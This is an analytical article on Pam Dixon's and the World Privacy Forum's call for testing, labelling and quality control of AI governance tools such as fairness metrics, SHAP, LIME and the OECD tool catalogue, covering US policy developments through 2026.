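# Pam Dixon's call for quality assurance of AI governance tools

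## Pam Dixon and the 2023 report behind the call

Pam Dixon founded the World Privacy Forum (WPF), a US nonprofit that researches privacy and data systems, in 2003 and is its executive director. Governments and companies now check AI systems with questionnaires, scoring sheets and software packages. Dixon argues that somebody should also test these tools, document what they are for, and correct them when they go wrong. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), an international survey of such tools, makes this case most fully. Her co-author, Kate Kaye, is a journalist and WPF's deputy director.

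Dixon had already spent years working on another kind of score, the numbers that data brokers, merchants and public agencies assign to people to predict their behaviour. The Los Angeles Times' *Data compilers’ secret scores have consumers pegged* (2014) gave some of her examples: a score for how likely a household is to pay its debts, a "churn score" for customers about to change banks or phone companies, and a health risk score that amounts to a guess at how sick someone is. Most such scores were secret, and few fell under US credit-reporting law. In *The Scoring of America*, Dixon and the privacy consultant Robert Gellman (2014) called on scorers to publish the name, purpose, scale and ingredients of every score, and on lawmakers to let people see and correct their own scores.

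She has also long been connected with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets policy standards. Dixon belonged to the expert group that drafted the OECD AI Principles of 2019. The OECD's *Pam Dixon* profile lists her as a member of later expert groups on AI risk and accountability, AI incidents and AI futures, and as co-chair of civil society work in its AI working party. Andrews writes in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that Dixon also helped create the OECD's public catalogue of AI tools, so some of her criticism applies to a project she worked on.

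### What counts as an AI governance tool

Kaye and Dixon define an AI governance tool as any "socio-technical" aid that helps people map, measure or manage an AI system and its risks, and so turns the principles of trustworthy AI into practice. Socio-technical means, roughly, that people and procedures count as part of the tool along with any code. The definition excludes laws and regulations but covers almost everything else, from a booklet of advice to a software library. Kaye and Dixon sort the tools into six types, though most tools combine several. The examples below come from the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tools & Features Comparison*.

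| Type | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | General advice and points to consider | The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
| Self-assessment questions | A checklist or questionnaire | Australia's Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide |
| Procedural framework | Steps or a suggested workflow | The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
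| Technical framework | Technical methods or detailed technical steps | AI Verify, a Singapore government testing framework |
| Technical code or software | Code that carries out a test | Code from the Veritas Initiative of the Monetary Authority of Singapore |
| Scoring or classification output | Criteria or a calculation that yields a rating | Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment |

Quality assurance is the routine checks, documentation and corrections that keep a product fit for its stated purpose. It has to differ between the rows of the table because a reader can disagree with bad advice, while a bad score can go straight into a decision and the person relying on it may never see how the tool produced it.

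### The four-fifths rule, on and off label

Doctors prescribe a drug "off-label" when they give it for a purpose the regulator has not approved. Kaye and Dixon borrow the term for technology used outside the setting it was made for. In medicine the practice is legal and often sensible, and the danger is greatest where evidence for the new use is thin. The same goes for measuring tools. An off-label tool lacks validation, which is evidence that it measures what its makers claim in the setting where people now use it.

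Their clearest case is the four-fifths rule, which comes from US hiring guidelines of 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer hires 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 35 of 100 from another. The second group's selection rate is 70% of the first's, so agencies would generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact.

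The legal inquiry starts with a flag. The law firm Hinckley Allen describes three stages. First, the person suing must show that a particular practice has a disparate effect. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing must identify an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. A ratio of selection rates cannot show whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, treats that as the central legal question for any such device in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026).

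The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. If the employer hires 10 of 20 applicants from one group and 7 of 20 from the other, the ratio is again 0.70, but the gap is now three people and could easily be due to chance. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, ran simulations and found that the rule often signalled adverse impact where the underlying groups did not differ. The rule can also miss real differences. Rates of 60% and 50% give a ratio of 0.83, which passes, yet among thousands of applicants a ten-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Under the regulation, smaller differences can still count as adverse impact when they are both statistically and practically significant.

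A programmer can turn the rule into a fairness test by keeping only the division and the 0.80 threshold. Kaye told VentureBeat that encoding the rule strips it of nuance, and that some tools apply it outside employment. In a lending model, there is no job for the criterion to relate to, and nobody has shown that 80% is the right threshold. AI Fairness 360, a software package that IBM developed, also includes a "Disparate Impact Remover" that alters data to shrink the disparity. It does so regardless of the cause, which an investigator would look into after seeing a low ratio.

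The choice of groups to compare also matters, and a fixed formula can hide its effect. If a system selects 60 Black men, 30 Black women, 30 white men and 60 white women from 100 applicants in each group, the selection rate is 45% for Black applicants, white applicants, men and women alike. The ratios of selection rates by race and by sex are therefore both 1.0, even though Black women are selected at half the rate of white women. Computer scientists call this fairness gerrymandering, and Kaye and Dixon list it among the hazards of automated fairness fixes.

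Since they wrote, the rule has lost much of its official backing in the United States. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), part of the US Justice Department, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines, including those that contain the four-fifths rule, adopt an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The EEOC is moving to rescind them. The National Law Review reported that the agency expects to take final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Experts interviewed for Maurer's (2026) *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* still advised employers to keep analysing adverse impact. These developments don't change software that already has the 0.80 threshold written into its code. Users abroad are unlikely to learn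 that the threshold's legal source is in doubt unless somebody maintains the documentation, which is the kind of upkeep Dixon is calling for.

### What the 38% figure measures

For *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon looked at more than 30 tools and related efforts, and reviewed in detail the 18 that fully met their definition. Seven of the 18, or 38.9%, mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that scholars had criticised: the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME. SHAP and LIME are popular techniques for explaining why a model produced a given output. The seven tools came from Chile's procurement agency, the Inter-American Development Bank, an Indian government think tank, two Singapore agencies, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the OECD.

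News coverage overstated this finding. Andrews wrote that more than a third of the tools had critical flaws, and VentureBeat wrote of "faulty fixes". But Kaye and Dixon chose the sample themselves, concentrating on tools from governments and multilateral bodies and leaving out corporate ones, so 38.9% is not an estimate for governance tools in general. The sample also had only 18 tools, so counting one more or one fewer as flawed would change the figure by more than five points.

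The tally also counts a passing mention the same as a built-in calculation. Singapore's AI Verify has a plug-in that runs SHAP. The GAO document merely names AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance that agencies might consider, and the authors object to one of several algorithms in that package. The Monetary Authority of Singapore counts as a case even though it cautions in one document that explanation techniques may introduce their own bias. It is also the only one of the seven to name the four-fifths rule directly. Where the others have a link to the rule, it is through software that builds on the 80% benchmark. The OECD catalogue counts as one case, although at least a dozen of its entries feature the criticised methods.

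Take SHAP and LIME out of the tally and four tools remain. Take out the four-fifths rule and six remain. So the finding rests mostly on the explanation methods, where "off-label" is a less comfortable description, since LIME's developers built it to explain model outputs. The complaint there is that the method can mislead even when people use it for its intended purpose. (The authors' own heading is wider: "off-label, unsuitable, or out-of-context".)

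Kaye and Dixon read documents and scholarly literature and interviewed experts. They did not measure harm or trace any bad decision to a tool. Kaye told Andrews that the researchers knew too little about the Monetary Authority's tool to say how much its reference to the four-fifths rule affected the algorithm. The review does establish that contested methods had reached the guidance of a financial regulator, a national audit office and a development bank, which is a good reason to investigate further.

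### From credit scores to governance tools

Dixon's argument does not depend on the exact percentage. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Governance tools are becoming a routine part of how organisations buy, build and approve AI.
2. A faulty tool gives its users false confidence, and they then correct the wrong thing or correct nothing.
3. Engineering, medicine, nuclear power and other mature fields check their products and instruments as a matter of course.
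4. AI governance tools therefore need checks of the same kind.

The claim about routine use has better evidence that the tools are available than that people use them. Kaye and Dixon found published tools on every inhabited continent, but they could not say how many exist, and a published tool may have few users. On false confidence, Dixon told Andrews that faulty measures lead to "very poor corrections". A team with a passing score may also stop looking for problems, in which case the tool has done more harm than having no tool.

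A sceptic should question the comparison with other fields. A laboratory can test a thermometer against a reference temperature, but fairness has no reference sample and its definitions conflict, as Kaye and Dixon acknowledge. Their answer is measurement modelling, a structured way of asking whether a metric captures what a policy is meant to achieve. They also cite work by Alene Rhea and colleagues, who audited two personality-prediction systems for hiring, found "substantial instability" in the scores and concluded that neither system was a valid testing instrument. The auditors could show this without settling what personality is. Some checks therefore need no agreement on the underlying concept, though a tool could pass all of those and still measure the wrong thing.

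Credit scoring is the historical precedent. Lenders began using credit scores in the 1950s. US law started to regulate credit reporting in 1970, but the scores themselves stayed largely hidden from consumers until 2000. Dixon and Gellman wrote in 2014 that other consumer scores were at the stage credit scores had reached in the 1950s. Kaye and Dixon extend the comparison to governance tools, which they expect to become part of the "analytical plumbing" of AI, widespread but mostly out of sight and rarely regulated. A score looks simple but needs careful interpretation. Credit rules eventually led to models being evaluated and errors corrected, and gave people a way to dispute a result. Kaye and Dixon would like similar measures for governance tools without waiting decades.

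The parallel with credit scores holds for secrecy and for misplaced trust in a number. It is weaker on validation, because a lender can check credit scores against who repaid, but there is no such outcome for checking a fairness score. It is also weaker on redress, because someone who is refused a loan knows it and can ask why, while a job applicant harmed by a badly tested fairness package will probably never learn that the package exists. If anything, this strengthens the case for checks before release, since complaints will not reveal the faults.

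### The remedies

Kaye and Dixon want three sorts of control. First, they want documentation and review. Every tool should come with its developer's name, its release date, any validation results, and instructions on where people should and should not use it. Second, they want control of conflicts of interest. IBM, Microsoft and Google have developed or distributed some of the measuring techniques while also building AI systems that those techniques measure. Kaye and Dixon want publishers to display prominently who paid for a tool and who provided it. Third, they want tools to fit policy goals, so that an agency that wants equal access to a service does not end up with a metric for something else.

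They recommend maintaining these controls with the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, a quality-management routine included in the international standard ISO 9001. An organisation plans a change or test, carries it out, checks the result, revises, and starts again. A related cycle, Plan-Do-Study-Act, puts more weight on learning from the result than on marking it a success or failure. For a package that applies the 80% threshold, the developers would first specify the intended setting, such as US hiring, and an acceptable rate of false alarms. They would then run the package on simulated applicant pools in which the groups do not differ, and on data designed to fool it. Next, they would count the false alarms and ask outside experts, including employment lawyers, whether the test itself was sound. Finally, they would publish the results, add a warning about small samples or change the code, and repeat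 the cycle with other data.

The cycle is a management practice and does not define a passing standard for tools. It also does not specify who should do the testing or pay for it. Kaye and Dixon concede that little is known about how existing quality standards would work for governance tools, and they expect a period of experimentation. They urged NIST and the OECD to take the lead in building what WPF calls an evaluative environment, meaning the test facilities, standards and shared evidence that people could use to check governance tools. Dixon told VentureBeat that concentrated effort could bring meaningful improvements within six months.

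## Requests to the US government to test the tools

In early 2024, soon after publishing *Risky Analysis*, the World Privacy Forum (WPF) responded to a request for public comment from NIST, the US federal agency for measurement and standards. NIST had asked how it should carry out its duties under President Biden's executive order on AI. WPF asked NIST to help build test environments for governance tools, help interested parties agree on standards for them, and write guidelines for evaluating the tools throughout their use. WPF thought the test environments mattered most.

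It also asked NIST to work on common labels, because documentation varied widely between tools. A label would carry the details that Kaye and Dixon had listed in *Risky Analysis*, along with a privacy and data policy. A publisher could easily fill in the developer's name and release date, but somebody would have to run tests before it could add the validation results and suitable uses. The most useful part of the label therefore depends on the test environment.

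WPF applied the same reasoning to tools that mark or detect AI-generated content. It knew of no standalone watermarking technique without flaws, and it cited research in which the accuracy of deepfake detectors differed widely by race. It wanted NIST to study such techniques in a setting free of conflicts of interest before they became standards.

### How SHAP divides the credit

WPF returned to the explanation methods SHAP and LIME as its main example. Both work with any type of model and have plenty of accessible documentation, which WPF thinks helped them spread.

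SHAP uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 for measuring how much each player contributes to a cooperative game. It treats the model's input features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. Suppose the output is 10 with no features, 14 with feature A alone, 12 with feature B alone and 20 with both. Shapley's rule divides the 10-point increase between A and B by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one contributes.

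| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 6 |
| B, then A | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

Adding an exact copy of A to the data as a third feature gives six possible orders. Whichever of A and its copy comes later adds nothing. A adds 4 in the two orders where it comes first, 8 in the one order where it comes after B and before its copy, and nothing in the other three. Its average is 16/6, or 2.67, and the copy gets the same. B adds 6 in four orders and 2 in the two orders where it comes first, for an average of 4.67.

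The model's outputs have not changed, but B is now the top-ranked feature. Even adding the values for A and its copy together gives 5.33 rather than 6. An official who wanted to know which factor weighed most in a decision would get a different answer because of how somebody laid out the data.

Exact copies of a feature are easy to find and delete, but real data is full of near copies, such as income and postcode. The modeller has to decide whether to treat these as one feature or two. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues, whom WPF cites, made the criticism that choosing which features count as players and which are redundant can affect the explanation.

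Another choice is how to leave a feature out. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other records, and different ways of filling it can give different credits. The calculation also grows quickly as features are added. The number of combinations doubles with each one, so 20 features give more than a million, and many packages estimate the answer instead of computing it in full.

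Users can also misread the result. In WPF's example, a model of California house prices yields a SHAP value of +0.92 for median income and −0.22 for the median age of the houses. Income raised this prediction relative to the baseline, and age lowered it. These values don't show that raising incomes would raise prices by that amount, or even that the model would predict such an increase.

Data scientists have made mistakes of this kind. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied users of SHAP-based tools in 2020. WPF reports that many could not accurately describe what the values represented and that some trusted the tools because they were popular, but it gives no figures for either finding. The survey helps explain how the method spread, but it is six years old and doesn't show how well practitioners interpret the values now.

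The evidence on adoption is about as old. Umang Bhatt and colleagues asked people at 30 organisations about explanation methods in 2020. Feature importance was the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form.

WPF's count of government tools is wrong. It wrote in the text that six tools from national governments mention SHAP or LIME, and that a multilateral organisation's catalogue contains 12 more items. Its footnote lists only four national tools, one each from Chile and India and two from Singapore. The other two entries are a handbook from the Inter-American Development Bank and the OECD catalogue. WPF seems to have counted all six entries as national tools and then counted the catalogue again.

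### Why LIME's answers vary

To explain a model's output for one case, LIME generates random inputs near that case, runs the model on them and fits a simple model, usually a straight-line one, to the results. The slopes of the simple model are the explanation. A second run draws different inputs, so the slopes can change.

For example, suppose a model squares its only input, and a user wants to explain the output for an input of 1, where the true slope is 2. If the random draw produced the inputs 0.5 and 1.1, the line through the two results would have a slope of 1.6. If it produced 0.9 and 1.5, the slope would be 2.4. The second explanation makes the input look 50% more important than the first does, although the model is the same.

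WPF wrote that running LIME again will give a different explanation, citing an interview with Tim Miller, an AI professor at the University of Queensland. That is too strong as a general statement, because in practice LIME draws far more than two points and gives more weight to the nearest ones, so the runs may differ only slightly. A user can also fix the random seed to get the same answer every time, although this only hides the variation.

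Deliberate manipulation is a more serious worry for anyone who relies on these methods in an audit. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to build a model that discriminates on real records but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanation points to a harmless feature. A company could use this technique to hide a biased model.

Specialists discuss all of this openly, but WPF complained that the knowledge had not reached everyone who uses, publishes or regulates the tools. This is its best argument for labels. A label on a SHAP package could warn users to check for duplicate features, to report how the software filled in missing features, and not to read a SHAP value as a causal effect.

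Better labels would still leave open the question of how to explain a complex model. In July 2025, about a year and a half after WPF's submission, the Trump Administration (2025) wrote in its AI Action Plan that technologists often cannot explain why a large language model produced a specific output. It proposed a research programme on the problem under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency.

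### Dixon's 2025 submission

That plan began with another request for public comments. Dixon signed the World Privacy Forum's (2025) reply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 14 March 2025. She argued that AI governance "will be automated, at scale", and that both good governance tools and quality controls for existing tools were scarce. In 2024 WPF had focused on faults in existing tools, but now Dixon also wanted the government to fund research into new ones.

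To address the shortage of quality controls, Dixon asked the White House to prioritize the metrology of governance tools. Metrology is the science of measurement, including how people check their measuring instruments. Her prediction about automation makes this more urgent, because a faulty tool can repeat its mistake in every system it checks, rather than spoiling one audit as a consultant who misunderstands fairness might.

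Her most concrete example was AI-enabled medical devices, whose makers often use governance tools to detect noise in the data or a poor fit between the algorithm and its task. Either problem can make a device less effective or cause it to malfunction. For example, a system that reads chest scans might have a monitor that should raise an alarm when image quality drops. If the monitor is too lax, nobody notices when the readings get worse, and if it raises too many alarms, staff learn to ignore it. Dixon wanted the government to study how such tools interact with the devices, and argued that the tools must be fit for purpose and tested.

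She pointed to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model. For more than 20 years, she wrote, the FDA has used voluntary consensus standards, which interested experts draw up under rules on openness and balance. She urged the White House to support such a standard for each AI-enabled device, of which there were already more than 1,000. Many of the standards that the FDA recognises, such as the one on risk management, apply to devices of all kinds, so she oversimplified when she wrote that the process yields a bespoke standard for each approved device. The precedent is still useful because it shows a regulator relying on standards that outside experts wrote, and WPF wants something similar for governance tools.

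### Checking the test environment

A test environment is also a measuring instrument, so somebody has to check it. The chain of checks for a shop's scale ends at a national standard that everyone accepts.

Neither fairness nor explanation has such a reference. To grade SHAP on the example above, the testers would have to know whether A's information should get 6 points or 5.33, but both figures follow correctly from Shapley's rule. If they picked one, they would fail tools that gave the other. Their certificate might also create the false confidence that WPF wants to prevent.

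*How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser at the time, who said on a conference panel in January 2024 that "a lot of those questions about how to measure is still unsolved research". Tabassi also said that, over a century of work, NIST had mostly evaluated systems in a laboratory, outside their context of use, and that this would not be enough for AI. This is a difficulty for WPF's main request, because off-label use is a problem of context, which laboratory tests leave out. A fairness package could pass every test on US hiring data and then be used for loans in Singapore.

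Testers can set up cases where they already know the answer. They can build a model that relies on race, run the explanation tool on it and check whether the tool identifies race as a factor. They can run LIME 100 times on one applicant and publish the spread of the results, or duplicate a column and report how much the ranking changes. The models that Slack and colleagues built to fool explanation tools would make a good screening test. The medical case is easier to test than fairness, because testers can add known amounts of noise to the images and count how often the scan monitor fails to raise an alarm.

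A tool that passed all these tests could still fail on a real system, where nobody has planted the answer. The tests are better at exposing bad tools than at certifying good ones. That is less than the word "validation" suggests, but buyers would still learn something most of them cannot find out for themselves. Tabassi's objection also suggests that a passing result should apply only to the setting the testers used, and that the label should name that setting.

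### What the government did next

WPF first joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that NIST had set up to work on guidelines and measurement. WPF was not on the inaugural member list that NIST (2024) published in February, but it had joined by May, with Dixon as principal investigator, according to World Privacy Forum's *WPF announces participation in the National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2024). In her statement, Dixon spoke of research on privacy and did not mention governance tools.

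By March 2025 Dixon was worried about the consortium's future. She told the White House that US support for it might have diminished, and said it had been absent from panels at the Paris AI summit where other countries' safety institutes were prominent. She asked for full funding and staff. Later that year the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, FedScoop reported.

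The Trump Administration's Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on building an "AI evaluations ecosystem", which sounds similar to WPF's "evaluative environment". The section recommends guidelines for federal agencies that evaluate their own AI systems, research on the science of measuring AI models, meetings at least twice a year on good practice, and test beds for trying out AI systems in secure, real-world settings. Almost all of this concerns AI systems and models. The exception is a recommendation that the consortium help develop a new measurement science to identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics". A metric must be tested before it can be called proven, so WPF could fairly argue that its request fits there. The similar wording is weak evidence that WPF's comments influenced the plan, since measurement science is part of NIST's ordinary work.

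Another part of the plan may make fairness tools harder to test. The excerpts in *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by the Washington think tank CNAS, include an instruction to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Many governance tools try to measure unequal treatment, and a federal agency under that instruction has less reason to ask how well they do it.

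NIST had meanwhile started a project on "zero drafts", preliminary standards that it writes with public input and then gives to private standards bodies. The two topics it chose, testing and documentation, closely match WPF's requests for test methods and labels, but the drafts are not about AI governance tools.

NIST (2025) announced an outline for an overarching framework to help practitioners design tests for particular AI systems. As of 30 July 2026 it was still an outline, and NIST said the draft would not focus on specific testing methods. Readers are therefore unlikely to learn from it whether to trust SHAP.

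Documentation has moved faster. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) covers only datasets and models. It leaves out whole AI systems, despite substantial public interest, because documentation for them had been studied less thoroughly. The first public draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July 2026, and NIST took comments on it until 16 September. The templates could cover a governance tool that is itself a trained model, such as a deepfake detector, but not a SHAP package, which is neither a model nor a dataset. NIST plans to pass the finished draft to the US committee that takes part in international AI standards, and does not expect to maintain it after that.

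Two other projects from the summer of 2026 also focus on testing AI systems. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance. Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). In August, NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing customised assessments in which organisations test an AI system through a set of events and tools. NIST was still inviting comments on the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification, which suggests that Tabassi's questions remain unsolved.

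None of these projects sets out to test governance tools, though the consortium comes closest. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, and described six task groups. One will look for gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation. Another will write templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and the tests run on them. A test template could easily include a line for the software that performed the test, with its version, validation results and known limits. If the members choose to include that line, it would give WPF much of the label it asked for in 2024.

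Two of the consortium's rules limit what outsiders can expect from it. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* provides the only statement that members may make in public about the consortium, which includes the sentence that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". The consortium will therefore not grade companies' governance tools. Members must also clear outside articles with NIST, so the public will learn about the work mainly from the agency.

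Kaye told Hendrix that AI companies should take part in evaluation but should not be "grading their own homework". IBM, Google and Microsoft, whose conflicts of interest had concerned Kaye and Dixon, all belong to the consortium, which raises the question of who should set the tests. WPF was also on the membership list when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. NIST had expected the group's work to resume in earnest that August. Dixon made her submission in March 2025, before the Action Plan, both drafts and the relaunch, so it does not show what she thinks of any of them.

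## The OECD catalogue and what a listing vouches for

Kaye and Dixon looked to the OECD as well as NIST because the OECD publishes one of the largest collections of governance tools, launched in 2023. In the introduction to its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the OECD says that tools are hard to find and that it is even harder to know which are the most effective. A directory makes tools easy to find, but WPF complains that this one does too little to help people know which are effective.

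The OECD sorts tools into three classes. Technical tools are mostly software for tasks such as detecting bias or explaining outputs, though the class also includes technical standards and certification. Procedural tools include guidelines, governance frameworks, codes of conduct and collective agreements. Educational tools include training programmes and guidance on designing inclusive systems.

Metrics have their own entries, often with a formula. Demographic disparity, for example, checks whether a group makes up a larger share of the rejections than of the acceptances. SHAP and LIME each appear twice, as software and as a metric. Users can also submit accounts of their experience with a tool, called use cases, which the OECD links to the tool's entry.

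### The flagged entries

Kaye and Dixon counted at least 12 entries that mentioned, recommended or incorporated measures they considered unsuitable, but their appendix names 15. The count of 12 seems to cover only the explanation methods, with nine entries based on Shapley values and three that use LIME. The other three are the fairness packages Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and BlackBoxAuditing, which draw on the four-fifths rule.

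Two of the 15, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, measure how much each training record contributes to a model's performance. They don't explain why the model produced an output, so most of WPF's criticism of misleading explanations doesn't apply to them.

AI Fairness 360 is a better example of the problem. The description in the OECD's *IBM AI Fairness 360* entry advertises more than 70 fairness metrics and 10 algorithms for reducing bias, for use in fields such as finance, human resources, healthcare and education. A hospital reading it would not learn that one of the algorithms, the Disparate Impact Remover, draws on a US hiring guideline.

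### The gatekeeper argument

Kaye and Dixon argue that anyone who hosts a collection of tools is a gatekeeper, responsible for ensuring that the tools are high-quality and fit for purpose. They note that specific laws often assign such duties in more mature product markets. They want publishers of large collections to require thorough documentation before listing any tool, however simple. Dixon called the OECD "the leading gatekeeper organization for AI governance tools" in VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*.

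The OECD designed a form for describing and comparing tools, and published it in *Tools for trustworthy AI* (2021) as the basis for the catalogue. Kaye and Dixon later rearranged the form's fields into ten groups and added fields of their own, drawing on product standards, consumer safety law and data protection law.

| Group in WPF's version | Kept from the OECD's form | Added by WPF |
|---|---|---|
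| General information | Name, description, link, organisation, country, date | Context of use, link to documentation |
| Technical specifications | Type of tool, platform, stage of the AI lifecycle | Nothing |
| Target audience | Intended users, policy area, geographical scope | Affected consumers and communities as possible users |
| Usability and accessibility | Resources needed | Ease of use, accessibility standards |
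| Trustworthiness | Fit with international AI principles | Ethics, privacy and security |
| Performance | Maturity | Validity and reliability, case studies, user ratings |
| Maintenance | How the developer updates the tool | Availability of support |
| Cost and licensing | Licence terms | Cost of using and testing the tool |
| Data policy | Nothing | Users' control over data, training on data, copyright |
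| Conflicts of interest | Nothing | Funding, commercial interests, affiliations, donors of open-source code |

The most important addition is the field for validity and reliability. WPF dropped the OECD's field for "expected benefits", such as a lower risk of system failure, which a developer can promise without testing anything. It also dropped the field for enforcement mechanisms, which is a loss because readers could use it to see whether a certifier, an ethics board or a regulator had any role in how people used the tool.

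WPF's version doesn't specify who should supply the evidence of validity. If developers fill in the field, many will just write that they have validated the tool. The conflict-of-interest group is easier to complete. For AI Fairness 360, it would record that IBM developed the package and donated it to a Linux Foundation body in 2020.

### How a tool gets in

Anyone can submit a tool, whether or not they made it. The OECD Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, then vets the submission for accuracy and objectivity. This could catch a wrong attribution or a sales pitch, but it only checks what the submitter wrote.

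Other tools enter the catalogue without anyone submitting them. A program finds them by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for AI projects with many stars and forks. A star is roughly a bookmark, and a fork is a copy that another programmer can modify. In one place, the OECD describes these projects as being in the 99th percentile for popularity (the top 1%), but in another it sets the threshold at the 90th percentile for each AI principle (the top 10%). The two figures may refer to different groups of projects, but the OECD doesn't explain the difference.

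Code that thousands of people use probably runs and has probably had its worst bugs fixed, but popularity is much weaker evidence that the results mean what users think they mean. SHAP's catalogue page showed 11,500 stars and 1,800 forks in February 2026. Kaur and colleagues had already found in their survey that some data scientists trusted such tools because they were popular.

ChatGPT then labels each imported project with the AI principles it serves, its purpose, its intended users and its lifecycle stage, and the OECD reviews the labels. ChatGPT presumably works from the project's own description, so a package that its developers present as a fairness tool will get a fairness label. A reviewer can confirm that the label matches the description without finding out whether the package makes anything fairer.

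Automatic import also makes WPF's framework harder to apply. When a program adds a project, its developers haven't applied for a listing and may not know they have one. Somebody at the OECD would have to ask the developers for validation results or fill in the fields without their help.

The OECD's named source for new metrics is Papers with Code, a database that linked research papers to their code. Meta, which owned the database, shut it down in July 2025, so the OECD's description is out of date.

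Twice a year the OECD invites organisations to update their entries and add new ones, and it says it removes any entry that nobody has updated for two years. This rule clears out abandoned projects, but it keeps a faulty package as long as somebody maintains its entry and could remove a sound checklist that needs no changes.

None of these steps requires anyone to run the tool on a case where the right answer is known. They can also miss errors in the entries. The OECD's page on SHAP calls the method "theoretically sound" and lists "feature independence" among its desirable properties. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee named three properties in the paper that introduced SHAP, and independence was not one of them. It is an assumption that simplifies the calculation, and it fails when features are correlated. A reader of the entry could conclude that SHAP works well on correlated features, which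 are the data most likely to make it misleading.

### Vetted, or not vetted

The OECD writes that its Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity". In a disclaimer on the same page, it states that the tools and metrics "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". The two statements are compatible if the staff check the description but not the tool, but readers have to infer this. It would be clearer to write that the OECD has reviewed the entry but not tested the tool.

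Companies have a reason to present a listing as an endorsement. Holistic AI, which sells AI audits and governance software, announced that the OECD had "accepted" five of its products, including its governance platform and its bias audits for a New York City law on hiring software. The company called them "approved tools". Its announcement omitted the disclaimer and ended with an invitation to book a demonstration. The OECD had accepted the entries in the sense that it published them, but a buyer would probably take "approved" to mean that somebody at the OECD had examined the products and thought well of them.

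The OECD's influence makes the misunderstanding more likely. Kaye told Hendrix that governments around the world look to the OECD for guidance, and that such organisations need to evaluate methods better before publishing them. A procurement officer who has to justify a choice may find it very convenient to cite an OECD listing.

### The case for an open directory

The OECD has good reasons not to certify tools. If a catalogue held 1,000 tools and one specialist could test each in a week, a single round of testing would take that person about 20 years. A tool tested for US hiring would need another test for lending, and new versions would make earlier results obsolete. The OECD would also become responsible for its verdicts, whereas its current disclaimer rejects responsibility for problems with the tools it links to.

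Strict entry rules could also exclude university groups and small charities, which may not be able to afford to write a validation report as IBM can. The OECD tells prospective contributors that the catalogue "can only exist with your contributions". A smaller, more polished collection might contain mostly the products of large companies, whose conflicts of interest worry WPF. The UK government has made the same choice as the OECD with its portfolio of AI assurance techniques, a partner of the OECD catalogue, and also warns that inclusion is not an endorsement.

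User reports may expose bad tools, as defenders of an open directory can argue, but that depends on who writes them. The OECD's *Tool use cases* includes one from Nvidia, which sells graphics processors, about using them to speed up SHAP in credit scoring. The UK portfolio includes the same case study, so two public collections now carry a company's account of its own technology, though neither endorses it. Bad experiences are less likely to appear, because few organisations want to publicise that they relied on a faulty fairness test, and many will never find out that they did.

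The OECD catalogue does include some criticism, such as a report which found that tools for auditing AI in recruitment are often inadequate for ensuring compliance with UK equality law. But the report has its own entry, so someone who goes straight to a recruitment audit tool may never see it.

The OECD also relies on self-reporting for its policy website, where governments describe their own AI programmes. Aaronson (2023), in *Building Trust in AI*, examined the programmes listed there and found that fewer than 1% had been evaluated. Some of what governments reported did not match their own websites, and in some cases there was no evidence that they had acted at all. That figure describes public policies, so it can't be applied to tools, but these findings are a reason to be cautious about self-reported entries in the catalogue.

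The objections to certification are strong, but they apply much less to disclosure. The OECD could add WPF's validity field to every entry and display "no evidence supplied" wherever it is blank. Small developers would stay in the catalogue, the OECD would not have to judge anyone's product, and buyers would see how little testing most of the tools have had. The OECD could also link each entry to research critical of the tool. This would take little time for SHAP and LIME, because Kaye and Dixon have already collected the papers.

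### What has changed since 2023

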